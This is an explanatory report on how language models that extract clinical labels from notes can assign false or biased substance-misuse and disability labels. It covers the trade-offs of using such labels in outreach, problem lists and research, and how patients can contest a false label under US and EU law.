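Models can also judge the same clinical facts differently depending on who the patient is. Sakib and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B gave false drug labels to men more often than to women when their notes mentioned alcohol or smoking. In *LLM-Guided Pain Management*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested this on a much larger scale, with ten models and 1,000 invented cases of acute pain, half of them in people with cancer.

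Each case came in 34 versions. One version described only a "patient", and the others added details such as race, income, housing, gender identity or sexual orientation. The models answered ten questions about each version, which gave about 3.4 million answers. They chose a pain treatment and rated, from 1 to 10, the patient's risk of addiction, risk of drug-seeking and likelihood of following medical advice. The team averaged these three ratings into a risk score, counting a low likelihood of following advice as higher risk.

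In the cases without cancer, the average risk score was 2.84 for someone described only as a "patient" and 4.27 for an unhoused patient with the same symptoms. Nearly two-thirds of this increase came from the expected compliance score, which fell from 7.39 to 4.66. The rest came from higher scores for addiction and drug-seeking, though there was no clinical reason to rate the unhoused patient higher on either.

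Race alone made little difference to the risk score, which shifted by 0.09 points or less for the groups described as White or as Black and male. The pattern for drug-seeking was also less consistent than the paper's summary suggests. Patients described as Black and unhoused scored highest, at 3.27, but those described as Black transgender women scored lowest, at 2.28, below the plain patient's 2.54.

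A higher risk score didn't always mean less pain treatment. In the cases without cancer, the models recommended opioids for 37.7% of plain patients and 41.0% of those described as Black and unhoused. Low-income patients also had a higher risk score, but their odds of an opioid recommendation were about a fifth lower than those of plain patients. The concern that a higher risk score leads models to withhold opioids therefore fits the results for low-income patients but not for Black and unhoused patients. More opioids aren't necessarily better care, and the study had no correct answers to compare the recommendations with.

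By contrast, Mass General Brigham's *Generative AI Model Study Shows No Racial or Sex Differences* reports that in an earlier study, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini suggested the same opioid treatment regardless of the patient's race or sex. This is compatible with the larger study, which found a small effect of race alone and its biggest differences in risk for housing and income. Neither study varied a prescription or an assistive device, so both give only indirect evidence on the errors discussed here.

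Even a model that ignored race could treat Black patients worse if their notes were worded differently. *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record* found stigmatizing language about diabetes, substance use disorder or chronic pain in about one in 40 hospital admission notes, and more often in notes about Black patients than in notes about White patients. Huang and colleagues changed the race in their notes but kept the wording the same, so their method would miss a disparity caused by differences in wording.

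### False labels weighed against missed ones

Mahbub and colleagues, who removed doubtful diagnoses from the VA's notes, consider a false diagnosis generally worse than a missed one. But a missed opioid use disorder can go untreated and end in an overdose, and a patient whose disability was missed may arrive at a clinic with no examination table they can get onto.

The harm from a wrong label depends largely on what staff would have done without the model. If they would have asked every patient anyway, a missed label leaves the patient no worse off, while a false one creates a new problem. But staff may stop asking once they have a model. Webster makes this point about Epic's score, which could reassure clinicians about the much larger group of patients labeled "low risk". Recording "not stated" is therefore safer than recording "no", because it leaves the question open.

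The balance can be written as a simple rule. Let F be the harm of a false label and M the harm of a missed one. If the probability that a label is true is p, storing it causes an expected harm of (1 − p) × F, and leaving it out causes p × M. Storing the label is the better choice when

> p > F / (F + M)

If a missed case is nine times as harmful as a false label, a hospital should act on any label with more than a 10% chance of being true. If a false label is nine times as harmful as a missed case, the hospital should act only when that chance is above 90%.

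Take the invented model from the start, which labeled 67 of 1,000 patients as misusing a substance. It was right about 18, wrong about 49 and missed two. For each use, the table sets the smaller of the two harms at 1:

| Use | Harm of a false label | Harm of a missed case | Total harm without the model | Total harm with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outreach call | 1 | 9 | 180 | 67 |
| Problem list, no human check | 9 | 1 | 20 | 443 |

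The same 67 labels would be worth having for an outreach program and would do great damage on the problem list.

The ratios in the table are invented, but the conclusion about the problem list doesn't depend on the VA team's view. The 18 correct labels outweigh the 49 false ones only if a missed case is more than 2.7 times (49 divided by 18) as harmful as a false label. Someone who thinks a missed use disorder is twice as bad as a false label should still keep these labels off the problem list until a clinician has checked them.

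#### Outreach

How much harm a false label does in outreach depends on how staff use it. A nurse who calls a pain patient to ask how the tablets are working does little harm if the model was wrong. A letter inviting the same patient to an addiction clinic could offend them, and someone else in the household might open it. In one earlier study, about 10% of patients who read their own records felt judged or offended. The outreach list should also stay out of the main chart, where clinicians would see the label without knowing about its 27% accuracy.

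Outreach staff can record what a patient needs instead of labeling the patient disabled. Writing "Needs a height-adjustable table" gets the patient the table without prompting anyone to guess about their quality of life.

#### The problem list

A label on the problem list can last for years and reach clinicians in every department. A missed diagnosis can also cause harm, because an emergency doctor may rely on the list when choosing a drug. But a clinician who suspects a use disorder can still ask the patient and add the diagnosis later. A patient may not know about a false entry, and if they deny having the condition, the denial can look like a symptom of it.

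A clinician's review improves the balance only if it removes enough false labels. Suppose that clinicians reject 45 of the 49 false labels and keep all 18 correct ones. Then 18 of the remaining 22 labels, or 82%, would be correct. That is much better than without review, but still below the 90% that the ratio in the table requires. If clinicians accept most suggestions because they are busy, the review removes few false labels, and their signatures make the labels look more reliable.

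#### Research

In research, false labels usually harm the conclusions rather than a particular patient. From the model's 67 labels, a research team would estimate the rate of misuse at 6.7%, when the true rate is 2%. If the team knows the model's sensitivity (90%) and specificity (95%), it can correct the group's rate with the formula used for judge models, even without knowing which 49 labels are false. The calculation is (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), which gives 2%.

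False labels can distort a comparison between groups that differ in how many people take opioids. Suppose a study includes 1,000 patients with cancer, 400 of whom take prescribed opioids, and 1,000 without cancer, 50 of whom do. In each group, ten other people misuse street drugs. If the model finds all of them but also mislabels a fifth of those with prescriptions as misusing drugs, it will flag 90 of the cancer patients and 20 of the others. Misuse would appear four and a half times as common in people with cancer, although the true rates are the same. Applying the same correction to both groups wouldn't fix this, so the researchers would have to measure the false positive rate in each group.

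## Correcting a false label and the law that applies

Researchers can correct an estimated rate of drug misuse without knowing which labels are false, but a patient needs the hospital to find and fix the false label in their own record. Patients in the United States and the European Union have a legal right to request this correction. How much that right helps depends largely on whether the hospital recorded where the label came from.

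Two invented patients serve as examples. The problem list of the man with the hip replacement contains "substance misuse: yes, current" because a model misread "Oxycodone 5 mg at night as prescribed". The other patient is a woman with normal sight who raises guide dog puppies for a charity. A model labeled her "disability: yes, vision" because her clinic note mentions a "guide dog at home".

### Finding out where the label came from

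The patient should first ask for the problem list and the notes it is based on. For a disputed label, the patient should also ask for the passage in the notes cited as evidence and the name of the person or software that made the entry.

Under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, a hospital has 30 days to provide records and can extend that period once. *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026) reports that a new rule cuts the deadline to 15 calendar days, with one possible extension of 30 days. The rule takes effect on January 19, 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report from GAO, Congress's audit office. Hospitals then have 180 days to comply, so the 30-day deadline remains in force until mid-July 2027.

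The hospital's search begins with the stored label. These two invented entries show how much depends on what the software saved:

| Field | Entry with its source | Entry without its source |
|---|---|---|
| Label | substance misuse: yes, current | substance misuse: yes, current |
| Note | surgical follow-up, March 3 | missing |
| Evidence span | "Oxycodone 5 mg at night" | missing |
| Made by | extraction model, with model and prompt versions | missing |
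| Accepted by | Dr. Lee, March 4 | Dr. Lee, March 4 |

Staff who see the first entry can open the note, read the two words after the quotation and see the mistake, but the second entry looks like Dr. Lee's own diagnosis.

A clinician's name on an entry doesn't prove that the clinician wrote it, because clinicians also accept suggestions and sign drafts from software. The software's log is better evidence of where a label came from. If there is no log, staff can run the model on the note again. Getting the same label would suggest that the model produced the original, though a hurried doctor could have misread the note in the same way. A different result proves little if the hospital has since changed the model or prompt.

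If a model produced the false label, other patients with similar wording in their notes probably have it too, and the hospital should look for them. If a clinician wrote the entry, it may rest on a conversation that isn't recorded in the note, so someone should ask the clinician before changing it.

### Why a label without a source is hard to remove

The man with the hip replacement can point to his surgical note, but a label with no cited source could be based on any note in his chart. If he has 40 notes and staff need five minutes to check each one, they would need more than three hours to confirm that none supports the label. Even then, someone could suggest that the evidence came from another hospital.

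Staff can sort the mentions of misuse by date to see whether later notes only repeat the label. If the problem list entry comes first and the later notes add no new details, their mentions of misuse are probably copies of that entry.

A hospital could decide in advance that a sensitive label with no traceable evidence goes back to "not stated" until a clinician has spoken to the patient. This would also remove some correct labels, but the clinician could restore them after that conversation.

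### Correcting the entry and its copies

The hospital should first mark the label as disputed, so that nobody relies on it during the review. A clinician then reads the source and, if necessary, talks to the patient. For the man, the corrected answer for misuse is "no", because the surgeon wrote "as prescribed". For the woman, the corrected answer is "not stated", unless the clinician adds that she has no difficulty seeing.

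If the hospital deletes the false label but leaves the note and the model unchanged, the model may well produce the same label the next time it reads the note. The database therefore needs to store the clinician's decision so that it overrides later output based on the same text.

Next, staff trace the copies:

| Possible copy | How to find it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Later notes | search the chart for the label's wording | ask the author to add a correction |
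| Alerts and risk scores | list the software that uses the label | recalculate the score and cancel the alert |
| Billing codes | check claims made after the label's date | correct any code based on it |
| Registries and research data | check the export logs | send the correction, or fix the next release |
| Other hospitals and clinics | check the record-sharing logs | send the correction and ask for confirmation |

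Some copies will be impossible to correct. If the hospital removed names and patient numbers before it sent data to researchers, there may be no way to tell which row is the man's.

The wording of the correction can cause a new error. A model that reads "substance misuse entered in error" may extract "substance misuse", much as Flan-T5 treated diagnoses from old problem lists as current. The hospital should keep withdrawn entries out of the text it sends to models and include a few such corrections in its test set.

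### The right to request an amendment under HIPAA

US patients can ask a hospital to amend information about them under section 164.526 of title 45 of the federal regulations. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Amendment of protected health information* (2020) gives the full text, and the section was still in the Code in June 2026, according to the contents list in the eCFR's *Privacy of Individually Identifiable Health Information* (2026), the government's online edition. The hospital may require a written request with a reason. The man could write:

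> Please amend the entry "substance misuse: yes, current" on my problem list. My follow-up note of March 3 records that I take oxycodone "as prescribed", and I have not misused any drug. Please tell me whether software made the entry, and send the correction to my family doctor, my pharmacy and anyone else who may rely on it.

The hospital has 60 days to act and can take another 30 if it explains the delay in writing. It can refuse on four grounds:

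| Ground for refusal | When it might apply to a model's label |
|---|---|
| The hospital didn't create the information | The label came from another hospital |
| The information isn't in the "designated record set" | The label exists only in a research dataset |
| The patient has no right to inspect the information | The label is in psychotherapy notes kept apart from the chart |
| The information is accurate and complete | The hospital believes the label |

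The first ground doesn't apply if the patient can give a reasonable basis for believing that the originator is no longer available to act, for instance because the clinic has closed. Otherwise the patient should apply to the hospital where the label began. If that hospital accepts the request and notifies another hospital that HIPAA covers, the second hospital must amend its record too. This is another reason to store each label's source, since a patient who doesn't know where a label began may waste 60 days asking the wrong hospital.

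The designated record set includes records a hospital uses to make decisions about individuals, as Health Information Compliance Alert's *To Amend or Not to Amend* explains. A problem list clearly belongs to it. An outreach list probably does too, because staff use it to decide whom to call. A table that researchers use only to calculate rates would normally fall outside it.

The fourth ground lets the hospital judge the accuracy of its own record, at least at first. The man's evidence is strong because the note contradicts the label. The woman's problem is subtler because "guide dog at home" is true. She should ask the hospital to correct the label and to complete the note with "raises guide dog puppies, no difficulty seeing". Without that addition, another model could make the same assumption.

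#### After the decision

Even if the hospital grants the request, the false label may remain in the record. At a minimum, the hospital must identify the affected records and attach the amendment or a link to it. A doctor who opens the whole entry will see the correction, but software that copies only the label field may leave it out. The hospital can do more than the minimum, and it should when a model made the false label.

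The hospital must also make reasonable efforts to tell the people the patient names about the correction, along with anyone else it knows has the information and could rely on it in a way that harms the patient. But the patient may not know whom to name. HIPAA entitles patients to a list of certain disclosures from the past six years, excluding those for treatment, payment and health care operations. The man could therefore receive an accurate list that omits every clinic to which the hospital sent his problem list for treatment.

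If the hospital refuses to correct the record, it must give its reason in plain language and let the patient file a statement of disagreement. The hospital can write a rebuttal, but it must link the whole exchange to the disputed record and include the exchange, or an accurate summary, when it next discloses that record. A patient who doesn't want to write a statement can ask the hospital to include the original request and the refusal with the record instead. The patient can also complain to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS).

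### Substance use treatment records

Another US regulation, 42 CFR Part 2, gives extra protection to records from substance use disorder programs. A legal briefing on Mondaq describes these as records created by a program subject to Part 2. In a general hospital, such a program might be an addiction unit, or staff whose main job is addiction care. A surgical clinic isn't one, so a label that a model makes from a surgeon's note generally gets only HIPAA's ordinary protection.

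Part 2 generally prevents anyone from using a treatment program's records against a patient in court without the patient's consent or a special court order. This protects a patient treated for heroin use at an addiction clinic, but it doesn't cover the false label given to the man who took oxycodone as prescribed, even though that label could harm him in a custody dispute.

HHS revised Part 2 in 2024. The changes took effect on April 16 of that year, with a compliance deadline of February 16, 2026, according to HIPAA Journal. Patients can now give a single consent for treatment, payment and health care operations, according to ICD10monitor's *Important HIPAA Changes You Should Know About*. Hospitals that receive the records can then share them under HIPAA's rules, so information from an addiction clinic can spread more easily. Part 2 still restricts using that information against the patient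 in court.

A model could read a letter from a methadone clinic in a general hospital's chart and extract "opioid use disorder: yes, in treatment". The court restriction should still apply to this information because it came from a Part 2 program. If the database keeps only the label, the hospital can't tell whether it came from the clinic's letter or the hospital's own surgical note, and so doesn't know which rules apply.

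### Clinical software and discrimination

Section 92.210 of title 45 prohibits discrimination through "patient care decision support tools". The eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2026) defines these as any tools, automated or not, that a hospital uses to support clinical decisions. The section applies to health programs that receive federal money from HHS, which include most US hospitals. An extraction model would count if clinicians used its labels when treating patients, but a model used only for research probably wouldn't.

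Since May 1, 2025, hospitals have also had to make reasonable efforts to find tools whose inputs measure race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. A hospital with a discharge score that uses "disability: yes" as an input would have to identify the score and deal with the risk, for example by checking the evidence behind the labels.

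It is less clear whether the duty to look for such inputs covers the extraction model, because the model's input is free text and disability is its output. A hospital would be wise to check the model anyway, because another tool may use the model's output as an input.

Section 92.210 covers discrimination, not accuracy. A model that mislabels patients at the same high rate in every group could comply with it and still be unfit for use. The section doesn't list a drug misuse label as a protected characteristic, though an addiction can count as a disability.

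Section 92.210 was still in the eCFR in July 2026, and there is no sign of a repeal since then, but HHS has changed related rules. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a new rule that ends the use of disparate impact under Title VI, the civil rights law on race, color and national origin. A practice has a disparate impact when it harms one group more than another, whether or not anyone intended it. Under the new rule, unequal error rates alone will probably carry less weight in a race complaint to HHS. In November, HHS also narrowed disability protections for people with gender dysphoria, according to the National Women's Law Center's *NWLC on Trump-Vance Administration’s Final HHS Rule Weakening Disability Nondiscrimination Protections* (2026). That change doesn't affect either of the invented patients.

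### The Americans with Disabilities Act

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) can protect someone who isn't disabled. Its definition of disability includes people with a substantially limiting impairment, people with a record of one, and people whom others regard as having an impairment. The HHS rule on clinical software uses the same three-part definition, according to the eCFR.

The woman with the puppies could fall under both of the last two parts. Under federal regulations, a person has a record of an impairment if someone has "misclassified" them as having one that is substantially limiting, which closely describes a false label of blindness. If a clinic turned her away because it expected her to need help with forms, she could argue that it discriminated against her, even though she isn't blind. The false label alone wouldn't be enough, because a mistake in a database isn't itself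 the unfair treatment that the ADA prohibits.

The ADA doesn't protect people when an organization acts against them because they currently use drugs illegally. But its definition of illegal use leaves out drugs taken under the supervision of a licensed health professional, so the man's nightly oxycodone doesn't count. The law also doesn't exclude a person who is "erroneously regarded as engaging in such use".

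That exception doesn't make him legally disabled. He would still have to show that someone treated him as having an impairment, such as an addiction. A false "opioid use disorder" label would help him show this more than "substance misuse", which could mean a single extra tablet. In a similar example from the Justice Department's 2022 guidance, an employer fires a worker after mistaking prescribed opioid use for opioid use disorder, and the department treats the worker as protected.

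Even if the misuse label were correct, a hospital couldn't legally refuse to treat the man's hip because of it. The ADA forbids denying people health services because they currently use illegal drugs, if they are otherwise entitled to those services. A doctor's refusal to prescribe more oxycodone would be harder to challenge, since the doctor could defend it as a medical judgment about risk. For most patients, getting the label corrected will be quicker than proving discrimination.

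### False inferences under European law

In the European Union, Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits using health data and other sensitive data unless an exception applies. One exception covers medical care by people bound by professional secrecy, and another covers research with suitable safeguards.

The Court of Justice of the European Union has interpreted sensitive data broadly. Case C-184/20, decided in 2022, concerned a Lithuanian law that required officials to declare their interests, some of which an ethics commission published online. The declarations included the name of a spouse or partner. The Court held that publishing the name counted as processing sensitive data, because a reader could infer the official's sexual orientation from it.

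Case C-21/23, decided in October 2024, concerned a German pharmacist who sold medicines through Amazon. Customers entered their names, delivery addresses and the products they wanted. The Court held that these were health data even if the medicines needed no prescription and were only probably, not certainly, for the customer.

Advocate General Szpunar, who advised the Court in the case, had recommended the opposite. He considered the link between an order and the buyer's health too uncertain, since people buy common medicines for relatives or just to have at home. His argument has some force, because if every weak clue counts, a great deal of ordinary shopping data becomes sensitive. The Court put more weight on the harm that such inferences can do.

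A 2023 ruling against Meta, C-252/21, fairly clearly establishes that a false inference can be sensitive data, which the rulings above don't directly address. The Court said that the prohibition in Article 9 applies whether or not the information revealed is correct. A false "disability: yes, vision" is therefore health data about the woman, and a hospital can't avoid its duties by arguing that the label doesn't describe her. In the United States the label would also be protected health information, since HIPAA doesn't require the information to be true.

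#### The right to rectification

Article 16 of the GDPR gives people the right to have inaccurate data corrected "without undue delay" and incomplete data completed. The woman could use it to have her label corrected and the ambiguous note completed. In March 2025, the EU Court of Justice held in C-247/23 that an authority may ask for the evidence reasonably needed to show that data are inaccurate. A copy of the surgical note should be enough evidence for the man.

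A mislabeled patient generally has stronger rights under the GDPR than under HIPAA:

| | HIPAA | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Time to act on a request for correction | 60 days, plus up to 30 | one month, plus up to two |
| Use of the label during the review | the hospital may continue | the patient can have it restricted |
| Origin of the label | only what the record contains | any available information about the source |
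| Who hears about the correction | people the patient names, and others likely to rely on the label | every recipient, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort |
| List of recipients | leaves out treatment, payment and operations | available on request |

The GDPR entitles patients only to "available" information about where their data came from, so it doesn't help them if the hospital never saved the source. National rules on medical records may require the hospital to keep the old entry as history. If so, the correction should be at least as visible as the mistake.

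In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR, including an exception to make it easier to develop AI with sensitive data. The proposal wouldn't change Article 16.

#### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk. Extraction software can be high-risk if it is a medical device that an outside body has to assess. Software that suggests diagnoses for a problem list might qualify, while a tool that only counts patients for research probably wouldn't. The act also lists some uses as high-risk, including emergency triage and public authorities' decisions on eligibility for benefits or health services.

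Under the original timetable, the duties start on August 2, 2026 for the listed uses and on August 2, 2027 for medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. As of December 2026, the duties for medical devices don't yet apply under either timetable. The original date for emergency triage and benefits has passed, so a hospital or agency needs to confirm that the postponement covers its system.

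High-risk systems must be able to log events automatically under the record-keeping duty, which could eventually help patients like the man with the oxycodone. But a log that shows only when the model ran won't be enough to explain his label. The hospital would still have to save the evidence span and the version of the note that the model read.
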